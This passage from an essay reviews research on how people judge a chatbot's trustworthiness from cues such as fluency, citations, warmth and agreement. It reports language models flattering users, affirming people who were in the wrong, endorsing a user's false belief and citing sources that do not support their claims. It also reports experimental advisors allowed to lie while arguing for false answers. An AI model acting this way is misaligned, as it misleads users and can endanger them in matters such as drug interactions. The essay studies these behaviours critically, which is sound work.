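However, Colombatto and Fleming compared the machine with an anonymous fellow participant who had no special skill. People may think a machine is more competent than a stranger but less competent than an expert. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues ran experiments about nanoparticles in sunscreen and found that people judged a scientist more trustworthy than a chatbot. Colombatto and Fleming's agents also wrote nothing, so the results concern how people interpret a choice and its timing, not how they read an argument.

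Speed is a poor guide to a chatbot's confidence. The time it takes to reply depends on the length of the answer, the hardware and how many people are using the service. Many current systems also write out their working before they answer, often at greater length for harder problems. A quick reply from one of these may mean that the question was easy or that the system did too little work on a hard one.

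### Fluency

Someone who explains a subject smoothly has usually explained it before, or at least thought it through, but a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong.

Readers seem to let fluency make up for mistakes. In a Dutch university study, *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. Participants had passed a quiz on the subject, so complete ignorance of it cannot explain the result.

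The ratings may have been equal because the fluent chatbot's better style offset its errors. Some participants may have noticed the mistakes and still preferred the more pleasant conversation. Others may have known enough to pass a quiz but not enough to catch a particular false statement. Someone who knew nothing about the subject would notice only the difference in style, so she would probably rate the fluent chatbot higher.

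Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar varied how conversational a chatbot was. The more conversational it was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Liao and Sundar suggest that conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition. Sundar adds that a reply to a person's own question seems tailored to them. A human advisor who repeats a customer's exact words has at least listened to her, but a chatbot can easily repeat the name of her medicine and the details of her situation in an answer that is wrong about the medicine.

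*Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (Kellij and Kerstholt, 2025) found that neither humanlike language nor information about the chatbot's reliability significantly changed people's trust. Smooth prose, a humanlike manner and a tailored reply are different things, so an experiment on one may not reveal much about the others. The result also gives some reason to doubt that a notice about reliability will correct the impression a chatbot makes.

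### Length and the number of facts

A long, detailed answer from a person suggests knowledge, because most people soon run out of things to say about a subject they don't understand, but language models don't have this limit. Steyvers and colleagues tested length along with confidence by prompting models for long explanations, short ones or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The replies without an explanation were about nine words long and gave only the model's confidence in its answer.

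Participants were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with hundred-word explanations and 0.57 with one-sentence statements of confidence. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to test the reasoning, and the model explained its wrong answers as fully as its right ones.

Longer arguments also have room for more factual claims, and these may matter more than length itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which language models tried to change the minds of tens of thousands of people in Britain about political issues. The researchers gave the models different strategies, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, and used other AI models to count and check the factual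 claims. The most persuasive strategy was to supply as many facts and as much evidence as possible. The density of factual claims accounted for about 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

That strategy also made the models less accurate. When GPT-4o followed it, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A model using the strategy could sound much better informed while misleading listeners far more often. Suppose an ordinary reply contains 10 claims and a fact-filled one contains 25. At those rates, the ordinary reply would contain about 8 true claims and 2 false ones, while the fact-filled reply would contain 15 or 16 true claims and 9 or 10 false ones.

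It isn't clear whether participants were responding to the arguments or to how much the model appeared to know. It is plausible that they were responding to the arguments, because facts about an issue are reasons, and people who believe more reasons for one side should move further towards it. The fall in accuracy is consistent with this, because made-up statistics can persuade careful listeners too.

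On the second interpretation, participants were impressed by the number of facts and barely weighed each one. *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984) shows that this can happen. Petty and Cacioppo used the proposed graduation exam again, this time with three or nine arguments that were either strong or weak. Students whom the exam would not affect agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even if the arguments were weak. For students who might have to take it, more arguments increased agreement only if they were strong.

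Hackenburg and colleagues did not separate the number of facts from their relevance in this way. A study could tell a model to add accurate facts that are on the subject but don't support its conclusion. If participants found these persuasive too, they would be responding to apparent knowledge.

The two readings also overlap more than this suggests. A statistic about immigration or taxes gives a listener a reason to change her mind only if she thinks it is correct. If she can't check it, she has to assume that the model is competent before the argument can affect her. A long run of precise figures may lead her to assume this, although an unreliable model can produce just as many.

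### Technical language and citations

A person who mentions CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down verapamil, has probably studied pharmacology or looked the drug up. Technical terms can therefore be a sign of training. But in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Daniel Oppenheimer found that readers thought writers who used needlessly long words were less intelligent.

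Jargon is more persuasive when it seems to explain something. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good, and others just restated the finding. Half of each kind also mentioned brain regions or brain scans that added nothing. People without training in neuroscience could tell the good explanations from the circular ones, but found the circular ones much more satisfying when they mentioned the brain. Students taking a neuroscience course responded similarly, but experts did not find the circular explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain.

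Circularity is one of the few faults a judge can find in an explanation without knowing any facts. The jargon made the writer seem knowledgeable, and it also made readers less likely to act on a weakness they could otherwise see. Expertise protected people, but a short course in the subject apparently did not, so a patient who has read a few web pages about her medicine is probably not protected either.

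*The Nonsense Math Effect* (Kimmo Eriksson, 2012) found a similar effect with mathematics. Eriksson gave people with postgraduate degrees summaries of real research papers, some with an added meaningless sentence containing an equation. Readers from the humanities, social sciences and several other fields rated the research more highly with the equation, but readers from mathematics, science and technology did not. Both experiments used human-written text, so they show how readers respond to technical language, not how often AI systems misuse it. A language model can name CYP3A4 correctly and still be wrong about what the tablets will do.

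An argument can look well referenced even when its citations don't support it. Citations seem to be a better sign of competence because a reader can open them, and even a careless human writer has to find a title that fits, but a chatbot can easily add a reference to every sentence. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) checked four early AI search tools and found that about a quarter of their citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. The tools whose answers seemed more fluent and useful tended to have less accurate citations. Four tools are too few to establish a general rule, and today's systems may cite more accurately.

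Readers seem to give answers credit for looking well sourced. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were chosen at random. People trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

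The last result is harder to interpret because participants chose whether to check the references. Those who opened the links may have already had doubts. For those who didn't, a random reference had the same effect as a real one because they couldn't tell the two apart.

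## Signs of integrity and goodwill: candour, warmth and agreement

Someone who is satisfied that a chatbot knows about drug interactions still has to judge whether it has told her everything it should, and whether it is serving her interests or just being pleasant. With a person, she might notice whether he admits doubts, mentions what he stands to gain or seems to care what happens to her. Like the careful tone in the earlier example, such behaviour is evidence only if honest speakers show it more often than dishonest ones, which depends largely on how hard it is for a dishonest speaker to imitate.

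### Admitting doubt and conceding points

A pharmacist can admit, without risking a sale, that he isn't sure how long a drug stays in the body, as long as he sounds sure that the tablets are safe together. He risks the sale only if he admits doubt about the claim it depends on. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes carries just as little risk. It appears beneath right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

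The doubts also have to fall on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions, get 80 right and express doubt about 20 answers. The first expresses doubt about 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 5 of its right ones. Its confident answers are then right 75 times out of 80, or 94% of the time, and its doubtful ones 25% of the time. The second spreads its doubts at random, so its confident and doubtful answers are both right about 80% of the time. The two would seem equally modest to someone who couldn't check their answers, but only the first chatbot's doubts would help her judge which answers to trust.

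*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that earlier language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, and warned that this leads people to rely too much on wrong answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots in real conversations, cites experimental evidence that a model's expressions of doubt can change how much people rely on its answers.

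In one such experiment, reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI system and some without. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) point out in *The Decision to Verify* that although participants could also search the web, those with the AI system did worse overall than those without it.

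Participants may have relied less on the system that expressed doubt because it seemed less competent, without considering its honesty. Fregosi and colleagues' participants similarly found an AI system less useful when it expressed low confidence. An honest advisor can therefore lose influence by admitting a doubt that a dishonest one would hide.

A speaker can also seem fair by mentioning arguments against his own conclusion. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of persuasion research found that messages which raised and refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages and made their sources seem more credible. Messages that raised opposing arguments without refuting them were generally no more persuasive than one-sided ones.

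Raising an objection and then answering it is the more persuasive approach, but it is also easier to abuse, because the speaker can choose an objection he knows how to answer. A chatbot might concede that Paxlovid interacts with many medicines and then explain, wrongly, that verapamil isn't one of them. The concession would be better evidence of integrity if it changed the advice. For example, the chatbot might tell the woman not to take the tablet until she had spoken to a pharmacist, which someone trying to sell her the tablets would find much harder to say.

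### Disclosing an interest, or arguing against it

Disclosing an interest may harm a dishonest speaker less than expected, because listeners may not discount what he says even though the disclosure gives them a reason to. In the experiment with the two index funds, the chatbot influenced participants just as much when they knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

Disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisors help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and paid some advisors more if the estimates were high. These advisors exaggerated more when they had to disclose how they were paid, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisors may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

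The company behind a chatbot usually decides whether the chatbot discloses anything. If a pharmacy's chatbot doesn't mention that the pharmacy profits from certain products, the pharmacy may have told it not to, or nobody may have thought to include the disclosure. A disclosure is useful to the customer, but it is better evidence of the company's candour than of the model's.

Arguing against one's own interest should be harder to fake. Herne, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *The Force of the Argument Source*, tested how people respond to it by asking 1,600 Finnish adults and 225 students to rate the quality of short political arguments from 0 to 10. An argument could come from a partial source who would benefit from the proposal, an impartial source with nothing at stake, or a reluctant source who stood to lose. For a proposal to build more wind plants, the partial source was the head of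 a company that builds them, the impartial source was a childless middle-aged person, and the reluctant source was someone who lived near a loud wind farm.

Participants rated arguments from reluctant sources, who argue against their own interest, about half a point lower on average than arguments from impartial sources, and they thought reluctant sources had little credibility. Partial sources, who have something to gain, did about as well as impartial ones, with a clear difference on only one of the six arguments. This was unexpected, since most earlier research had found partial sources less persuasive than impartial or reluctant ones. Herne and colleagues suggest that people may suspect reluctant sources of having a hidden motive.

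The experiment is weak evidence that such arguments fail, because participants often did not see the sources as reluctant. Participants rated how far each argument served its source's interests, and the average scores for reluctant sources ranged from 4.3 to 5.6 out of 10, close to the middle of the scale. The analysis also adjusted for how expert and trustworthy participants found each source, which may have removed part of the effect of the source's interests. The results suggest that a speaker gains little by arguing against his interest unless listeners recognise the interest and believe it is real.

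A dishonest speaker can exploit this by inventing an interest that he appears to argue against, for example by claiming that he used to hold the opposite view. A genuine case involving an AI system might be a pharmacy's chatbot that sends a customer to a cheaper shop. The pharmacy gives up a sale, and the customer can confirm the price. Even so, a few small sacrifices like this could win trust that the chatbot later uses to recommend something expensive. A chatbot's criticism of the company that built it is much weaker evidence of integrity, because the chatbot can produce it as easily as any other text.

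Of all the signs of integrity, a claim to be honest takes the least effort, since anyone can write "to be completely transparent" in front of a false statement. A promise is better evidence if other people can catch the speaker breaking it. In Hendriks and colleagues' study, participants gave high integrity ratings to a neurologist whose group had pledged to publish all its data, and his colleagues could have checked whether he did. Similarly, a user could test a chatbot's promise to admit ignorance by asking about a drug she has invented. A confident description of the drug would show that the promise is unreliable, but an honest reply would show less, because the chatbot might still fail to admit ignorance about real but obscure drugs.

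To isolate the effect of apparent integrity, researchers would have to vary how candid an AI system seems while keeping its apparent knowledge and friendliness the same. *When the Bot Breaks the Script* (Xiang, Kim and Jensen, 2025) at least measures these impressions separately, examining how AI replies that break the normal rules of conversation affect users' judgments of trustworthiness, expertise and benevolence. Much of the other evidence about chatbots comes from experiments that vary warmth or agreement, so it bears only indirectly on apparent integrity.

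### Warmth as a sign of goodwill

A warm advisor has a friendly manner, and an agreeable one takes the listener's side. Either may lack goodwill. If the woman hopes to take both tablets tonight, a pharmacist with goodwill will tell her not to, perhaps curtly. People still treat warmth as a sign of goodwill. They have some reason to with human advisors, since most people find it tiring to be kind for long to someone they don't care about. That reason doesn't apply to a language model, which can keep up the same tone with millions of users.

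Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested the effect of a conversational style on 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant asked one question from a prepared list, and the assistant replied with false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims, according to McVerry, was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The more conversational style raised trust.

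The researchers also varied whether participants were warned about errors or could check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to click it before going on, while the rest could ignore it. A final group had neither the icon nor the button. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

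People who clicked by choice may have been more doubtful to begin with, but that can't explain any effect among those who had to click. In both groups, the assistant always gave false information, so any fall in trust was an improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether the button would help people separate true answers from false ones or would make them doubt everything. The button also depends on there being evidence to find, so it would do little for someone asking about two drugs that nobody has studied together.

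Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a warm or neutral chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it was warm.

Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots. Some checked everything and others checked nothing, so they were not especially likely to check the wrong answers. People who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but people who used an ordinary web search did not. The questions were trivia, such as which country has the most forest per person, and participants received only £0.10 per question answered. They might have checked more carefully if their health had been at stake.

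Other research on warmth is mixed. Kellij and Kerstholt found no significant effect of humanlike language on trust. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, although it made the chatbot seem less risky. They also cite an experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial advisor more even though its guidance was worse. A friendly manner can apparently raise trust in bad advice, but not reliably.

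### Agreement as a sign of honesty

Agreeing with someone also takes little effort, and it seems to affect how honest an advisor appears as well as how kind. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, using questions about personal conflicts. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. Eleven language models disagreed with that verdict 51% of the time on average.

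In one experiment, 800 people each described a real conflict in their lives to a version of GPT-4o and discussed it over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Participants whose model took their side became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the model's replies as better and were more willing to use it again.

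Participants also trusted the agreeable model more. They rated its ability and reliability 8% higher, and what the researchers call moral trust 9% higher. The moral trust score combines six qualities, including truthfulness, integrity and goodwill. Agreement therefore improved their overall impression of the model's character, but the score does not show which quality improved most. Many participants did not notice that the agreeable model was taking sides, since they described it as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the disagreeable one.

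The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of sycophancy. The researchers had told one model to excuse participants and the other to condemn them, so neither gave balanced advice. Part of the gap may reflect dislike of a model that found fault regardless of the facts. It is also unclear who had been right in these private conflicts, so although agreement made people surer of themselves, the experiment does not show that it made them mistaken. In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues used written scenarios in which the consensus among other people was that the main character was in the wrong. Readers were also more likely to side with the character, and to trust the model, if it excused the behaviour.

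In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) question the comparison with Reddit, where arguing with people is normal. They instead compared AI and human advisors in the same kind of live text chat. Some of the 572 participants acted as the human advisors. The others decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, either after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or without any advice. If a participant won the lottery, the researchers split the prize as that person had chosen.

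The AI still affirmed what participants planned to do more often than human advisors did, in 87% of conversations compared with 47%. Participants also trusted the AI much more, rating it 5.64 out of 7 on average, against 4.35 for human advisors (d = 0.92, or almost one standard deviation). The trust score combined ratings of honesty, competence, effort and loyalty to the participant's interests, so it covers all three parts of apparent character.

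Much of that gap may come from a difference in effort. The AI wrote about 525 words in each conversation and the human advisors about 65. The AI was also more likely to share facts about the charity and to give reasons for its recommendations. The human advisors were anonymous strangers with little reason to try hard, so the result doesn't suggest that people would trust a chatbot more than a friend or a financial advisor.

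Participants who said their advisor had agreed with their first opinion and reassured them about it tended to rate the advisor as less manipulative, with a correlation of about −.4 for both AI and human advisors. These questions measured perceived sycophancy without using the word. Participants may have reasoned that an advisor who endorses their plan is not trying to change it. That reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because an advisor may flatter people to keep them coming back, or to win trust that it can use on another question.

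Despite the large difference in trust, average donations were similar. Participants gave £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The ratings alone would have suggested that the AI had much more influence.

The result doesn't show that trust has no effect on behaviour, because the two kinds of advisor recommended almost the same thing. When they named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and people suggested £35.90, so someone would have donated about the same amount whichever advisor they followed. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions.

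Agreement also makes reliance harder to measure. Suppose a participant plans to give £30, hears that £30 is a generous amount and then gives £30. She may have trusted the advisor completely or ignored it. The weight-of-advice formula can't distinguish these cases, because her first choice, the advice and her final choice are all the same. The advisor could have made her more confident in her plan, but Maier and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between the groups either. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, by contrast, the two models took opposite positions, and people's intentions differed.

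The AI also adapted its advice to its listeners. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the prize, it gave the whole £97 to the charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested giving much less. There is no correct amount to give to charity, and an advisor with goodwill would consider whether the person needs the money. The change is therefore not necessarily a warning sign, though it might seem one by the earlier test for integrity, which checks whether a model's answer changes once the user has revealed a preference. Adapting the answer to the listener would be dangerous if the question were whether two drugs interact.

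### Whether warmth means lower accuracy

If warmth and accuracy are at odds, a judge might treat a warm tone as a reason for caution. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training models to sound warmer makes them less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 model replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

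Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The increase was larger when users seemed upset or stated a false belief, reaching 11 points for false beliefs and 12.1 points when users also mentioned their feelings. In one example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and tells him he is right.

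The training process itself does not seem to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. The models are older than today's leading models, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect.

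Warmth is still a weak cue for someone choosing between chatbots. If a model is wrong on 20% of questions, a 7.4-point rise in its error rate lowers the chance that a given answer is right from 80% to about 73%. Differences between models can easily be larger than that, so a warm new model may be more accurate than a cold old one. The experiment also compared whole models, so it doesn't show that a single model's friendlier replies are its less accurate ones. The results give a better reason to be careful about what one tells a chatbot. The woman with the two drugs might get a more accurate answer by asking whether they interact, without adding that she is frightened and thinks they are probably fine.

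Warmth may also be useful, because correct advice does no good if the listener rejects it, and people may find it easier to accept bad news from someone who seems to be on their side. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a month-long study of 67 people, participants judged news items 21% more accurately on average with an AI system's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The study did not test whether a warm tone contributed to the improvement.

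Cheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence from their experiment with written scenarios, which also varied whether the model sounded like a machine or a close friend. Their estimates imply that the friendly tone raised moral trust in the model when it told readers they were in the wrong, but not when it took their side. With the friendly tone, readers gave the two responses about the same moral trust. An advisor may therefore be able to disagree with people without seeming to lack integrity or goodwill. But the tone did not change readers' judgments of who was right, so it did not make the disagreeing model more persuasive.

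Whether warmth does more good than harm depends on how much it changes both accuracy and reliance. Suppose a neutral advisor is right 80% of the time and people follow its advice 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. In 100 cases, they follow 48 pieces of good advice and 12 of bad. If a warm advisor is right 73% of the time but people follow it 80% of the time, they follow about 58 pieces of good advice and 22 of bad. That is about ten more of each, which would not be worthwhile when bad advice can put someone in hospital. If the warm advisor were still right 80% of the time, people would follow 16 more pieces of good advice and only 4 more of bad. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would preserve accuracy.

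## Learning whom to trust when the right answer is never shown

An advisor's manner is at best indirect evidence of how often it is right. Its past answers can be much better evidence. Suppose the woman with the two drugs thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be an expert that is always right about interactions or a guesser that is right half the time. She asks it about four other pairs of drugs, and her pharmacist confirms all four answers. A guesser would get four right only once in 16 attempts, so the probability that the chatbot is an expert rises from 50% to about 94%:

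0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/16) ≈ 0.94

Without the pharmacist, she can't score the four answers, and asking 40 more questions wouldn't help. Goldman, who thought track records might be the best evidence about experts, therefore relied on cases such as eclipses, where anyone can eventually see who was right.

When people do see outcomes, they can correct for an advisor whose stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Judging by a model of their choices, participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) at first expected an AI system to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence. After 50 trials, their expectations closely matched its accuracy, whether it had been overconfident or underconfident.

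### Using agreement in place of outcomes

A judge who never sees the right answer still has her own opinion, and she can notice how often an advisor shares it. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, worked out what she could learn from this. On a question with two possible answers, she and the advisor agree if both are right or both are wrong. If she is right with probability p, the advisor is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, the chance that they agree is

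pb + (1 − p)(1 − b).

An advisor who is always right (b = 1) agrees with her with probability p, and one who is always wrong (b = 0) agrees with probability 1 − p, a gap of 2p − 1. If she is right 70% of the time, they agree with her 70% and 30% of the time, a gap of 40 points. If she is right half the time, both agree with her half the time, so she can't tell them apart. If she is right only 40% of the time, the advisor who is always wrong agrees with her more often, so she will prefer that advisor.

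Real advisors differ less than this, which makes agreement a slow way to learn whom to trust. If a judge is right 70% of the time, an advisor with 80% accuracy agrees with the judge 62% of the time and one with 60% accuracy agrees 54% of the time, so a 20-point gap in accuracy becomes an 8-point gap in agreement. The expected gap would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance after about 40 questions to each advisor if the judge saw the right answers, but would take about 290 with agreement alone.

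She can do better by considering how sure she was of her own answer. If she is 95% sure, and right to be, an advisor who disagrees is probably wrong. If she was guessing, the disagreement is hardly evidence against the advisor. Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people use their confidence this way as a rough substitute for feedback.

In one experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, with the difficulty adjusted so that each person was right about 71% of the time. After each answer, participants heard from one of four computer-controlled advisors and could revise their answer. Two of the advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others heard each advisor about 100 times and never learned which answers were right, but the more accurate advisors still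 influenced them more. They also rated the more accurate advisors as more trustworthy, though that difference was not statistically significant.

This worked because the advisors' errors were independent of the participants' errors. In a second experiment, one advisor was right only 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time, because it tended to share their mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed agreement, not accuracy. Their revised answers depended somewhat on accuracy, but more on agreement. The agreeable advisor agreed slightly more often when participants were wrong (83%) than when they were right (79%), so its agreement should have made them less confident.

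People and chatbots may well share mistakes, since a popular misconception can appear in both a user's reading and a model's training text. A sycophantic chatbot is worse, because it will agree with a user no matter how often she is wrong. She can partly guard against this by writing down her own answer before asking and leaving it out of the question.

### Five conversations with an AI advisor

Jones and colleagues studied what people learn about an AI advisor over several conversations. Participants first answered all 30 of the puzzles described earlier and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the puzzles with an advisor, which argued for an assigned answer to each, and answered those five again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, and it was allowed to lie. The researchers warned participants that the advisor might not always be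 correct.

The advisor built a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all of them, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how many participants then switched to the advisor's side. "Answers shown" means participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Advisor right in all four | Right in two | Right in none |
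|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI conversation, answers shown | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. AI conversation, answers not shown | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. AI conversation, answers shown | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. AI conversation, answers not shown | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3. Bare hint, answers shown | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3. Bare hint, answers not shown | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4. AI conversation, answers shown | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4. Human conversation, answers shown | 51% | 45% | – |

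The 123 students in the first experiment learned from the feedback, but less than they should have. They had felt unsure about the fifth puzzle, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. An advisor that had been wrong on all four previous puzzles still persuaded 61%. With only two choices, that record was a reason to pick the answer the advisor didn't recommend.

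In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but never saw the correct answers. The advisor's record then made no difference.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the answers or not. It also made persuasion harder by using, as the fifth puzzle, the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor therefore always argued for a wrong answer on that puzzle, and the 67% who followed the previously helpful advisor gave up a right one. They had some reason to, because the advisor had been right every time before, while they had just learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. Among participants who did not see the answers, the previously unhelpful advisor was slightly more persuasive than the helpful one, but the difference could easily have been chance.

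Some participants in this experiment received only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but a good record still made them more persuasive when participants saw the answers. Jones and colleagues conclude that people may simply have learned that the advisor's answer was reliable. They could have learned this without forming any view of the advisor's character.

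In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults talked to either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them saw the correct answers. A good record made the AI more persuasive but had little effect on how persuasive the human advisors were. This may be because the humans more often said false things, which could make a judge doubt them even after learning that their answer was right. Human advisors made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the true answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that the helium in a balloon makes it defy gravity.

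GPT-5 won 83% of its disagreements with participants in the first conversation, before it had a track record. After four right answers it won 90%, which was not a significant increase. Trust in the AI started high, and the main effect of feedback was to lower that trust when the AI was wrong.

### Why agreement could not help

The finding that people learned nothing without feedback depends partly on how the researchers chose the early puzzles. They gave each participant four puzzles that the participant had already answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. Each participant was therefore right half the time (p = 0.5), and the advisor agreed with them exactly twice however accurate it was, so agreement carried no information. Weighing agreement by confidence couldn't help either, because participants had been very sure of all four answers.

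Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may have blocked the kind of learning that Pescetelli and Yeung found. Their experiments therefore show that people could not judge the advisor from its conversation alone, but not that people never learn without feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own profession, where she is usually right, should learn something about how far to trust it from its disagreements with her.

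A more natural selection of these puzzles would not have helped much, though. When participants were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. At that accuracy, an advisor who is always right would agree with them only 10 percentage points more often than one who is always wrong, and nobody could detect that difference in four conversations.

### Who resisted false answers

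Participants also judged the arguments on their merits, but only to a limited extent. Across the first and fifth conversations of all four experiments, AI advisors won 81% of disagreements when they argued for the true answer and 71% when they argued for the false one. This gap was about 1 percentage point among participants who had been 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. People mostly consult chatbots when they are unsure, which is when the true answer had almost no advantage.

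The truth had no advantage when advisors gave only bare hints, so its advantage seems to depend on the advisor having to defend its answer. Some false answers are hard to defend. One puzzle was to find the day on which a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it conceded 54% of the time. Across all the puzzles, AI advisors conceded in 8% of the conversations where they defended a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one.

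Resisting a false answer did not make participants distrust the advisor that gave it. In the early conversations of the third experiment, participants who never saw the correct answers accepted 81% of the true answers that the AI argued for when they disagreed, but only 48% of the false ones. Yet by the fifth conversation, they still followed the unhelpful advisor at least as often as the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer without being sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

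Flattery was the advisor's tactic most closely linked to success. When the AI's opening message flattered the participant, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had begun the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. Flattery was also not essential. GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered participants in only 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

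Participants who said they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more difficult to persuade. Those who reported more knowledge of physics, logic or probability answered more of the puzzles in those subjects correctly at the start, but they were no more difficult to persuade.

### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found a similar willingness to follow wrong answers when people could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. Futurism reports that in an experiment with 359 people, those who used the chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. Some of those who followed wrong answers might have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

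Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) write in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong also became more confident, and that neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure removed the pattern. They add that Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would decline to answer. Someone who can't tell whether an advisor is reliable may do best to decline, as the woman with the two drugs would if she waited for her pharmacist.

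Marcoccia and colleagues tested this with 3,132 people in five experiments. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always say that they didn't know. Some could also ask an AI model. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The pattern was the same when the advice appeared automatically.

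The advice was nearly always wrong. Across the conditions without payment, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. So some participants with the AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

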